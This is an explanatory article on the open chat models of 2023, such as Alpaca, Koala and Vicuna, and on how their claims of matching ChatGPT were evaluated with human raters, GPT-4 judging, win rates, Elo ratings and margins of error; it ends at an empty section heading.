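# The open chat models of 2023 and how they were evaluated

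## How open base models led to a wave of chat models

The open chat models of 2023 were chatbots that universities, companies and volunteers made by further training language models with open weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download open weights, but the licence may still forbid some uses, so open weights are not the same as open source. The wave began in March 2023, days after the weights of Meta's LLaMA models leaked, and ran through the rest of the year. Many releases came with a parity claim, a statement that the new model equalled or nearly equalled a named proprietary one. That was usually ChatGPT, which in these comparisons means the GPT-3.5 version, not GPT-4. Wolfe, in *Imitation Models and the Open-Source LLM Revolution*, recalled how quickly researchers came to believe that open models would dominate, and called the first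 evaluations "somewhat cursory". Much of the later argument was about how to measure such models.

### Base models and instruction tuning

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given "The first man on the moon was", it supplies a likely next word, then another. This makes it awkward to use. Willison (2023) explained in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that people who wanted a poem from such a model had to type something like "Here is a poem about pandas:" and let it continue. A plain request for a poem works only after instruction tuning, which is further training on requests followed by the answers a helpful assistant would give. The training method hardly changes, since the model still learns to predict the next word.

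Instruction tuning can greatly improve a base model's output. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) ran OpenAI's base GPT-3 on 119 language tasks and scored its output from 0 to 100 by word overlap with reference answers. The base model scored 6.8, and after instruction tuning it scored 39.9. Most of the base model's output was irrelevant or repetitive, and the model failed to stop at the right point. T5-LM, a base model with a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 25.7 on the same tasks, so the 6.8 is probably a poor measure of the knowledge GPT-3 already had, which tuning made usable.

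University researchers understood all this before 2023, but they lacked a base model worth tuning. GPT-3, Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla were closed, and the models available for download were weak. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where blind guessing yields 25%, the open GPT-NeoX scored 33.6% and the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's earlier OPT scored 26.1%. Most groups could not train something better from scratch. The smallest LLaMA took 82,432 GPU-hours to train, and the largest took over a million. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford wrote that academic research on instruction-following models had been difficult because no easily accessible model came close to OpenAI's.

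### LLaMA's release and leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had sought the best model for a given training budget. But a developer trains a model once and then runs it many times, so a small model trained for longer can cost less overall. The usual recipe was to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens (pieces of words). Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) found in *LLaMA* that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens. They trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, all from publicly available text, two thirds of it filtered web pages from the CommonCrawl archive. The 13-billion-parameter model could run on a single GPU.

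The main claims for LLaMA were that the 13B model outperformed GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks, and that LLaMA-65B was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM. The results mostly support these claims, though Touvron and colleagues took many of the rival models' scores from those models' own papers. LLaMA-65B was weaker on MMLU, scoring 63.4% against 67.5% for Chinchilla and 69.3% for the largest PaLM, which the team attributed to training on fewer books and academic papers. A single quick instruction-tuning experiment raised LLaMA-65B's score to 68.9%.

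GPT-3 dated from 2020, however, and stronger models had since appeared. The LLaMA paper also gives a score of 77.4% for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. LLaMA-13B, the base for several of the best-known chat models, scored 46.9%, and LLaMA-7B scored 35.1%. LLaMA-13B's thirty-point deficit in exam knowledge is a reason to be cautious about claims that a tuned 13-billion-parameter model had nearly caught up with ChatGPT.

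Meta at first restricted access to LLaMA. Its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) set out a noncommercial research licence, with access granted case by case to approved academics, civil society, government and industry laboratories. The model leaked about a week later. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to 3 March, when someone posted a torrent, a file-sharing link, on the forum 4chan. Copies spread fast, and according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone filed a request on Meta's own code page to add the torrent link there. Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its release strategy. It also seems to have tried to limit the spread, as Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described a copyright takedown notice against a copy on GitHub, the code-hosting site.

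*Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) describes a debate between people who wanted outsiders to be able to inspect models like LLaMA and people who feared misuse. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

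The leak let more people get LLaMA's weights, but the licence still restricted anything built on them to noncommercial use. Taori and colleagues published their data and training recipe in mid-March but held back their tuned weights while they asked Meta for guidance. Groups that wanted a model businesses could use had to start from a different base model, so Databricks built Dolly 2.0 on Pythia, a freely licensed family of base models from the research group EleutherAI.

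### What made the copies cheap

To turn a base model into a chat model, a group still needed thousands of requests with good answers. People write these slowly and tend to think of the same few kinds of task. In December 2022, Wang and colleagues published Self-Instruct, a method for generating them with a language model. It starts with a pool of 175 tasks written by hand. A program picks eight instructions from the pool and prompts the model to continue the list with new ones. At first all eight are human-written; in later rounds, six are human-written and two are generated. The model then writes an input and an answer for each new instruction. Filters remove near-duplicates and malformed items, the rest join the pool, and the cycle repeats. Using GPT-3, this method produced 52,445 instructions for about $600.

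One of the paper's authors checked 200 examples and judged only 58% of the answers correct and acceptable. Tuning on the data still worked, perhaps because even the wrong answers mostly had the right form. In the original method GPT-3 learned from its own output, but the paper also includes a variant in which a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrote the answers. The model tuned on those did 10% better in human ratings. For Alpaca, Taori and colleagues had text-davinci-003 write both the instructions and the answers, for under $500. Tuning a model on a stronger model's answers is called imitation training, and it became the standard method of 2023. OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models, which gave the Stanford group another reason to rule out commercial use.

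ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, was an even cheaper source of answers. LMSYS, a group of students and faculty from Berkeley and four other universities, collected about 70,000 of these conversations for its Vicuna model. Its announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), describes converting the web pages back into plain formatted text, dropping poor or inappropriate samples, and cutting long conversations into pieces that fit the model. Unlike Alpaca's data, the conversations included real users' questions and exchanges of several turns. Their answers also came from ChatGPT, which wrote longer replies than text-davinci-003. Taori and colleagues had already noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and attributed this to text-davinci-003, which had generated its training data. Tuned models thus picked up the style of their source, including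 the length of its answers, which would matter once judges began comparing answers side by side.

The third saving was in the training itself. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and the computer has to keep extra running records for each one it adjusts. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original weights frozen and trained a small correction beside them. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix W, a LoRA-tuned layer computes

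Wx + BAx

in which B and A are two thin matrices. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, with r often below ten. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the width of LLaMA-7B, full tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 65,536. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged base model, and afterwards one can add BA into W so that the finished model runs no slower. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file to store for each tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

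LoRA was only partly responsible for the wave, though it often gets credit for all of it. Alpaca and Vicuna used full fine-tuning on eight rented data-centre GPUs, and Alpaca's run took three hours and cost less than $100. LoRA made fine-tuning possible on consumer hardware. By 14 March 2023, the *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) project had code to reproduce Alpaca within five hours on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers. Its developers could also share just the small correction file and leave users to find the base weights. In *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues released a compressed version of their model that ran on an ordinary processor.

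Fine-tuning Alpaca took three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. Meta had used 82,432 GPU-hours to train its base model, about 3,400 times as many. Training Vicuna cost around $140 for the 7-billion-parameter version and $300 for the 13-billion-parameter one.

### The main releases, March to October 2023

The table lists the main chat models and base models released or described in papers over these months. The last column gives the kind of evaluation that came with each, but not the result. "Vicuna questions" are the 80 questions written with GPT-4 for the Vicuna release, which many later papers reused. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval are later question sets for which GPT-4 judges the answers.

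| Model | 2023 | Base model | Data for tuning | Evaluation offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | March | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003 | Blind comparisons by five of the authors |
| GPT4All | March | LLaMA 7B | About 800,000 GPT-3.5 answers | Prediction error on the Self-Instruct test set |
| Vicuna | March | LLaMA 7B, 13B | 70,000 ShareGPT conversations | GPT-4 scores on 80 questions |
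| Koala | April | LLaMA 13B | ChatGPT conversations and public datasets | Comparisons by crowd workers |
| Dolly 2.0 | April | Pythia 12B | 15,000 examples written by Databricks staff | Standard benchmarks |
| OpenAssistant | April | Pythia 12B, LLaMA 30B | Conversations written by volunteers | Human preferences against ChatGPT |
| WizardLM | April | LLaMA 7B | Instructions that ChatGPT made harder step by step | Human comparisons on the authors' own test set |
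| LIMA | May | LLaMA 65B | 1,000 hand-picked examples | Human comparisons on 300 prompts |
| Guanaco | May | LLaMA 7B to 65B | About 10,000 OpenAssistant conversations | GPT-4 and human judges on the Vicuna questions |
| Falcon | May | Its own, up to 40B | Chat data, much of it from ChatGPT | Open LLM Leaderboard |
| Orca | June | LLaMA 13B | Millions of explained answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 | GPT-4 scores, plus exam and reasoning benchmarks |
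| Llama 2 | July | Its own, 7B to 70B | Human-written answers and human preferences | Human ratings on about 4,000 prompts, plus benchmarks |
| Mistral 7B | September | Its own | Public instruction datasets | Benchmarks, plus MT-Bench |
| Zephyr | October | Mistral 7B | Conversations by GPT-3.5, preferences by GPT-4 | MT-Bench and AlpacaEval |

Eight of the fourteen chat models were built on LLaMA alone, and more than half were trained on output from OpenAI's models. Their evaluations had much less in common. One team counted its own members' votes, another hired crowd workers, and another used GPT-4 as the judge. They also mostly used different questions, so a reader in the summer of 2023 could not compare the results, even where each evaluation was sound.

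### The measuring tools

A multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU has an answer key, so scoring takes little work and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. With some 14,000 test questions, random variation also averages out. But people don't use chatbots mainly to answer multiple-choice questions. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that it is very hard to write a program that grades answers to open-ended requests, so evaluators usually use pairwise comparison, in which two models answer the same request and a judge picks the better answer. The judge can be a person or another language model, which is called a model judge.

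The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins. This number depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a model wins 40 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 10. Its win rate is 57% if ties are dropped, 56% if each counts as half a win, and 50% if they count as losses. A paper can also report how often the model "won or tied", which is 62.5%.

Win rates compare two models at a time. For a ranking of many, Zheng and colleagues borrowed the Elo system from chess, which gives each player a single number. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected share of wins for A is

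E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the expected score to 64%, and a lead of 200 raises it to 76%. After each comparison, A's rating changes by K × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, E_A is A's expected score, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. A model therefore gains more points for beating a much stronger opponent than for beating a weak one. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them.

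Any use of judges raises the question of whether two of them would agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who hand out "acceptable" nearly every time will agree nearly every time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance alone, given how often each judge uses each label. If two judges agree on 85% of answers and each accepts half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If each accepts 90% instead, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to 0.17. In the Self-Instruct study, two authors who had settled their standards beforehand graded model answers on four levels and reached a kappa of 0.58. On the coarser question of whether an answer was acceptable, they reached 0.75. These figures are respectable,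 but the two judges had written the test questions themselves, and outsiders would probably agree less.

Then there is plain luck in which questions end up on the test. For a win rate p over n independent comparisons, with no ties, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

When two equally good models are compared on 80 questions, the win probability p is 0.5 and the standard error is √(0.25/80), or about 5.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, or plus or minus 11 points, so a model that wins 60% of the time is hard to tell from one that is no better than its rival. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. An interval of plus or minus 5 points needs about 385 comparisons, and plus or minus 1 point needs about 9,600. The formula also assumes that the questions are a random sample of what people ask, but a list of 80 written with GPT-4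 is not. It also ignores any bias in the judge, such as a preference for long answers, which adding questions does not reduce.

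## Alpaca and Koala: small tests with human judges

On 13 March 2023 a Stanford group announced Alpaca, the first LLaMA chat model to attract wide attention. Five members of the group had compared its answers with those of an OpenAI model, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. On 3 April a Berkeley group announced Koala, which it had tested by paying outside raters to judge its answers. Both tests were small and used human judges, as was usual before most judging was done with GPT-4.

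### Alpaca's recipe

The Stanford recipe is a simplified version of Self-Instruct. Wang and colleagues had prompted GPT-3 in separate steps, but Taori and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 for the instruction, input and answer at once. In their prompt, which Willison reprinted, they asked for a list of 20 varied tasks with answers and filled in the first three from the 175 that Wang's group had written by hand. The model continued from the fourth. They repeated this until they had 52,000 different instructions, at less than a cent each. Alpaca cost under $600 in total, including the fine-tuning.

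The prompt for text-davinci-003 also included an instruction to keep each answer under 100 words, so that model's usual style was probably not the only reason Alpaca's answers were short.

In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the faculty authors, attributed much of Alpaca's performance to LLaMA rather than to the tuning, and called the base model "still a key bottleneck".

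### Ninety wins to eighty-nine

The five judges were Alpaca's student authors, who compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. The questions came from the Self-Instruct evaluation set, which Wang and colleagues wrote by thinking of areas where people might use a language model, such as email, social media and programming. Some of the tasks need expertise to grade, like turning first-order logic into plain English, so Wang's group did its own grading instead of hiring crowd workers. The Stanford students could give the same reason for doing their own. They were still grading their own model, but blinding probably worked better than in most such tests because Alpaca had learned its style from text-davinci-003.

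Alpaca won 50.3% of the 179 decided comparisons, with a standard error of √(0.503 × 0.497/179), or 3.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 43% to 58%, or roughly 50 Elo points either side of equality. Text-davinci-003 was probably not winning 60% of such comparisons, but it could easily have been winning 55%. Either result would have been remarkable for a 7-billion-parameter model with $600 of tuning, but 179 votes were too few to establish the "very similar performance" described in the announcement.

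The Self-Instruct set contains 252 instructions, 73 more than the two models' reported wins combined. The announcement gives neither the number of ties nor the number of instructions compared, so the students may have declared 73 ties or used only part of the set. If all 73 were ties, Alpaca's win rate would be 36% with ties counted as losses and 50% with ties counted as half wins, and its "won or tied" share would be 65%. Counting ties as half wins would also narrow the interval to about 45% to 55%.

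The test may also have slightly favored Alpaca, whose training data grew out of 175 seed tasks written by the same University of Washington group that wrote the test. Some of the same ideas about what people ask for probably shaped both sets. Wang and colleagues report that they wrote the seeds without reference to the test set, so this is not contamination in the usual sense.

An even score also doesn't show whether the answers were good. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) made this objection to head-to-head scores in general, because a ranking doesn't measure how often the top model invents facts or answers only part of a question. Yann Dubois and Percy Liang worked on both Alpaca and *HELM Instruct*. In *HELM Instruct*, judges rate each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including completeness and conciseness.

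Within a few months, the Stanford group ran a larger test, reported in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave 34 candidates a trial of 25 questions, kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time, and paid a median of $21 an hour. The test had 805 instructions, including all 252 from Self-Instruct, and the raters had to pick a winner each time. A LLaMA 7B model tuned on the full Alpaca data won 40.7% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, with a standard error of 1.7 points.

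That is almost ten points below the students' figure, or 2.3 standard errors of the difference, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The questions, the judges and the treatment of ties had all changed, so it is unclear which of them lowered the score. The new judges were also noisy, and a single rater matched the majority vote of three others only 66% of the time. Agreement by chance would be 50%, so kappa is about 0.32.

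The same test is good evidence that the tuning worked. Untuned LLaMA 7B won only 6.5% of its comparisons. A version tuned on just 10,000 of the 52,000 Alpaca examples won 44.3%, so most of the examples may have been unnecessary.

GPT-4 was a harsher judge than the human evaluators. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, tuned the larger LLaMA 13B on Alpaca's data and had GPT-4 compare its answers with text-davinci-003's on the same 805 instructions. The tuned model won 21.9% of the comparisons. This figure probably understates the model's quality, because they also found that GPT-4 strongly favoured long, varied answers, which training on Alpaca's data did not produce.

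### How text-davinci-003 became ChatGPT

The students compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003, not with ChatGPT. The announcement lists text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT as separate models, but it also labels text-davinci-003 "GPT-3.5", a name that many readers associated with ChatGPT.

How far ChatGPT was ahead of text-davinci-003 depends on the length of the answers. When Dubois and colleagues told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters, their human raters preferred it to text-davinci-003 only 52.9% of the time. The same paper cites a win rate of 89% for ChatGPT without the limit, from the automatic ranking AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval used a language model as the judge, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model could draw with text-davinci-003 and still be well behind ChatGPT in ordinary use, where it had no such limit.

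Press reports quickly lost this distinction. In the headline of *The genie escapes*, New Atlas wrote that Stanford had copied "the ChatGPT AI" for less than $600, and a picture caption said Alpaca performed similarly to ChatGPT. Further down, the article calls the model Alpaca was compared with "ChatGPT's underlying language model", but it also includes the Stanford group's warning about the limits of the test. Futurism, which had found the story in New Atlas, also described text-davinci-003 as the model underlying ChatGPT.

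The confusion also appears in research papers. *RECOST* (2024), a paper on choosing training data, says the Alpaca examples came from "Chat-GPT or GPT-4". The original examples came from text-davinci-003, though other researchers later made a version with GPT-4's answers.

A forum user who linked to the announcement by Taori and colleagues took Alpaca's near-tie with text-davinci-003 as support for a suspicion that human feedback helps but is not essential. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers, while Alpaca had only learned to copy examples. The near-tie is weak support for that suspicion, because the test result is also compatible with a 43% win rate. In AlpacaFarm, the Stanford group then added reinforcement learning from human preferences to its model tuned on 10,000 examples,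 and the win rate rose from 44% to 55%. Some of that gain may have come from length, since the answers became much longer and the raters liked longer answers.

### The printed errors and the end of the demo

Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation of Alpaca "may be limited in scale and diversity", and it covered only single requests, without any follow-up. They published an answer in which Alpaca gives the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma, and another that presents misinformation about random seeds in well-written prose. They also warned of toxic output and stereotypes.

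The most telling caveat from Alpaca's developers is that the model seemed to hallucinate (state false things as fact) often, "even compared to text-davinci-003". If so, Alpaca was less reliable than text-davinci-003, even though the judges preferred the two models equally often. Perhaps few of the questions required factual knowledge, or the judges missed or forgave some errors.

The announcement came with a public demo, which the group closed on 21 March, eight days after launch. The group told AI Business that it did so because of "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters", and that the demo had mostly done its job of making the research accessible. The filter was OpenAI's moderation service, which screens for harmful content and does not check facts. The headline of AI Business' *That Was Fast* attributes the closure to hallucination, which may have played some part, but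 the group did not mention it in its statement.

### Koala and its paid raters

Xinyang Geng, Arnav Gudibande and five colleagues at Berkeley made Koala by tuning LLaMA on dialogues from the web, many of which contained ChatGPT's answers. According to GPT-3 Demo's short directory entry, *A dialogue model for research purposes by UC Berkeley*, the team prioritized the quality of the dialogues over their number.

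Koala's developers paid crowd workers to compare answers on two question sets, the Self-Instruct set from the Alpaca test and one of their own. Their own set has 180 questions, according to *AlpaGasus* (2023), a later paper that reused it. These questions are messier than the Self-Instruct ones. In one, the user pastes in a coursework question about curriculum evaluation and a response to it, then asks how well the response answers the question.

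According to GPT-3 Demo's summary, Koala mostly beat Alpaca and was on a par with ChatGPT in half of the cases. If "on a par" includes ties as well as wins, ChatGPT won the other half outright and Koala won less than half, so the two were not equal. The result was also no more precise than Stanford's, since a share of 50% on 180 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points each way. Koala soon had competition from other open models, and *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) places it slightly behind Vicuna in the public evaluations of the time.

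Paid raters have no stake in the model, which removes one objection to the Alpaca test, but they tend to know less about the subject of each question and have less time for it. Koala's makers came to see this as a serious problem. In May 2023 all seven of them, with Charlie Snell, published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a critical study of models like their own (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They hired about 70 crowd workers to compare new ChatGPT imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, leaving out coding questions because such raters could not review the answers reliably. The raters judged roughly 70% of the imitations' answers equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers concluded that raters without expertise or much time to check could miss factual errors in a confident, well-organised answer. If so, hiring more such raters would have made Koala's score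 more precise but no better as a measure of accuracy.

### How far "preliminary" excuses the tests

Such tests are usually defended on the grounds that the groups that ran them called them preliminary and released enough for others to do better, which is largely true of Alpaca. The Stanford group published its data and code, asked readers to try the model and report failures, and listed a more rigorous evaluation first among its plans. The Stanford Daily counted more than 2,400 people who had made their own copies of the code by 2 April. Dubois and colleagues took 200 real requests from Alpaca's short-lived demo and checked that eleven systems scored much the same on these as on the 805 test instructions in AlpacaFarm (r² = 0.97). The Berkeley group also opened a public demo, and 156 of the 805 instructions came from Koala's question set.

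The defence is weaker for the claim that most people saw. On launch day, Willison quoted the opening of the announcement, which said without qualification that Alpaca "behaves similarly to OpenAI's text-davinci-003". The announcement now puts "On our preliminary evaluation of single-turn instruction following" before that claim and says "qualitatively similarly", but Willison, at least, had already repeated the stronger version. The claim was also harder to check than the release suggested. The group withheld the weights, so once the demo closed, outsiders had to retrain the model before they could test it.

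Money was not the main obstacle to a larger test. Once AlpacaFarm's raters and 805 instructions were in place, comparing one model with text-davinci-003 on every instruction cost $242, while Alpaca's training data cost up to $500.

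## Vicuna: "90% of ChatGPT quality" on 80 questions

On 30 March 2023, between the announcements of Alpaca and Koala, LMSYS released Vicuna-13B along with a test that needed no human raters. GPT-4 wrote the questions and marked the answers. LMSYS announced the result under the title "An Open-Source Chatbot Impressing GPT-4 with 90%* ChatGPT Quality". The 90% figure became one of the most repeated parity claims of the year, usually quoted without the asterisk.

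### Training on shared conversations

The team started from LLaMA 13B, the Stanford group's training code and about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT. The Stanford code handled one request and one answer at a time, so the Vicuna team changed it to let the model read a whole conversation but learn only from the chatbot's turns. They also raised the maximum text length from 512 tokens to 2,048. Longer texts need far more GPU memory and time, so the team saved money by renting spot instances, cloud machines that are cheap because the provider can take them back at any moment. This cut the cost of the 13B run, which took a day on eight GPUs, from around $1,000 to around $300.

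Answers averaged 373 tokens in a later, larger version of the ShareGPT data, compared with 65 in Alpaca's data. These figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the Vicuna team.

### The questions and the judging prompt

The Vicuna team thought Alpaca's test set was too easy, because the best chatbots answered it so well that people struggled to tell them apart. They prompted GPT-4 to write harder questions and chose ten in each of eight categories. These included roleplay, Fermi problems (rough estimates built up from a few assumptions), and a combined category for coding and mathematics, so only about ten questions tested the two skills together. *Orca* (Mukherjee, Mitra et al., 2023) lists nine categories for the same 80 questions because it counts coding and mathematics separately.

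Five chatbots answered all 80 questions: LLaMA-13B, Alpaca-13B, Google's Bard, ChatGPT and Vicuna. The team paired Vicuna with each of the other four, which made 320 comparisons. For each one, a program pasted the question and both answers into a single prompt and sent it to GPT-4.

The prompt, which Mukherjee and colleagues reprint, first describes GPT-4 as a helpful and precise assistant for checking the quality of answers. The question and the two answers come next, followed by instructions to rate the answers' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and to give each assistant an overall score from 1 to 10. GPT-4 has to write the two scores alone on the first line and a full explanation underneath. It also has to avoid bias and make sure that the order of the answers does not affect its judgment.

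Because level of detail was one of the four criteria, a long answer had an advantage even if GPT-4 had no length bias of its own. The instruction about order did not work. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to ChatGPT on 51% of the questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 24% when it came second.

### From 638 points to 90%

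Each model's scores on the 80 questions add up to a total out of 800. The first three columns below are from the announcement, and the last is Vicuna's total divided by its opponent's.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna relative to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

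The 90% in the title is rounded down from the relative score in the last row, 92%, which is Vicuna's total divided by ChatGPT's on the same questions (638/693). ChatGPT averaged 8.7 points per question and Vicuna averaged 8.0.

LMSYS published a second result from the same judgments, but it got much less attention. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, or 36 of the 80, so ChatGPT won the other 44. The announcement does not separate Vicuna's wins from its ties, so Vicuna may have won far fewer than 36.

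The two figures are compatible because a relative score depends on how far behind a model is, and GPT-4 usually gave both answers high marks. If it had given ChatGPT a 9 and Vicuna an 8 on every question, Vicuna would have lost all 80 comparisons and still had a relative score of 89%.

According to one sentence in the announcement's summary, Vicuna reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Bard, and outperformed LLaMA and Alpaca in more than 90% of cases. The first figure is a ratio of total scores, while the second is a share of questions. If the team had used a share of questions for ChatGPT too, the figure would have been 45%, even with every tie counted in Vicuna's favour.

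Neither result came with a margin of error. For a share of 45% on 80 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 56%. *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning with less memory, repeats the comparison with ChatGPT and reports a relative score of 94.9% for Vicuna, with a margin of 4.5 points. The original 92% falls within that range.

### An untuned model at 68%

The announcement also included a bar chart of each model's score as a percentage of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 never compared LLaMA or Alpaca with ChatGPT directly, so their percentages have to be calculated from their comparisons with Vicuna. LLaMA scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, or 73.9% of Vicuna's total, and Vicuna scored 92.1% of ChatGPT's total. Multiplying the two percentages puts LLaMA at 68% of ChatGPT. The same calculation gives 76% for Alpaca and 93% for Bard. These results match the chart, whose values Willison (2023), in *Leaked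 Google document*, lists as 68%, 76%, 92%, 93% and 100%.

LLaMA-13B had no instruction tuning, and Zheng and colleagues print a reply in which it repeats one phrase about the money supply with small changes. Since such a model still scored 68%, a score of 90% cannot mean nine tenths of ChatGPT's ability. Vicuna closed three quarters of the gap between LLaMA's score and ChatGPT's, and Alpaca closed one quarter. Vicuna's improvement is still large for $300, at least in the qualities that GPT-4 rewarded.

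How close a weak model comes to ChatGPT's score depends on the questions and the scoring method. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 harder questions, each with a follow-up, and had GPT-4 score one model's answers at a time. LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 out of 10, about a third of ChatGPT's 7.94. Vicuna averaged 6.39, about 80% of ChatGPT's score.

Chaining the comparisons through Vicuna also assumes that its answers earn the same score whatever they are compared with. The same 80 answers earned 704 points beside Alpaca's and 638 beside ChatGPT's, a difference of 66 points, which is more than the 55 by which Vicuna trailed ChatGPT. GPT-4 evidently scored answers partly by contrast with the other model's, so the total of 638 describes Vicuna next to ChatGPT and has little meaning on its own. Dividing each model's total directly by ChatGPT's 693, without chaining, raises LLaMA to 74% and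 Alpaca to 84%.

### Vicuna on other tests

Within three months, Mukherjee's group at Microsoft and the Vicuna team had each compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT on other questions. Mukherjee's group was promoting its own model, Orca, and had an interest in showing that earlier models were weaker than they seemed. The Vicuna team had no such interest, but its results also suggest that Vicuna was weaker than it had seemed.

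| Test | Questions | How graded | Vicuna relative to ChatGPT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna questions | 80 | GPT-4 | 92% | LMSYS |
| Awesome Prompts (roleplay) | 164 | GPT-4 | 87% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | GPT-4 | 80% | Zheng and colleagues |
| WizardLM prompts | 218 | GPT-4 | 77% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| MMLU | About 14,000 | Answer key | 74% | Zheng and colleagues |
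| AGIEval (admission and professional exams) | 3,546 | Answer key | 64% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 5,511 | Answer key | 48% | Mukherjee and colleagues |

Of the seven tests, the one in the announcement was the most favorable to Vicuna. Changing only the questions, with GPT-4 still judging, lowered the score by up to 15 points. The gap was widest on the tests with an answer key, where fluent or detailed writing earns no credit.

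These percentages also don't measure fractions of ability. On MMLU, Vicuna scored 52.1% and ChatGPT 70.0%, but random guessing would score 25%. Subtracting that from both scores lowers Vicuna's result from 74% of ChatGPT's to 60%. The two lowest figures in the table may be unfair to Vicuna. Mukherjee and colleagues counted only the first capital letter of each reply as its answer, which penalised any model that wrote other text first. Vicuna probably did that often, because it was trained on chatty conversations. They also warn that ChatGPT's training data may have included BIG-Bench questions.

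The gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT varied by subject. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues calculated how often each of six models beat the others. Vicuna won 47.5% of the time in the humanities, compared with 53.8% for ChatGPT, but only 18.0% in mathematics, compared with 63.8%. Someone who used both mainly for writing or general questions could reasonably have found them similar. Vicuna also led the open models in the early public votes on Chatbot Arena.

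### What the asterisk said

LMSYS put an asterisk in the announcement's title and explained in a note that the figure comes from "a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4" and that more rigorous evaluation is needed. It repeated the warning twice in the text, calling the method "not yet a rigorous approach". LMSYS also acknowledged that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics and that GPT-4 was "not very good at judging coding/math tasks", so GPT-4's judgments were unreliable in an area where Vicuna was weak.

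Zheng and colleagues later gave an example of how such judging fails. The question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One model answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 declared $295 correct, adding 100 + 90 + 90 to get 295. When they asked GPT-4 the question on its own, it correctly answered $280, so seeing a wrong answer had apparently misled it.

These warnings were unusually frank for a product announcement. But in the title, the part most people would see, the only warning was an asterisk. LMSYS later dropped even that, listing the announcement on its software's download page as "Impressing GPT-4 with 90% ChatGPT Quality".

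### How the figure spread

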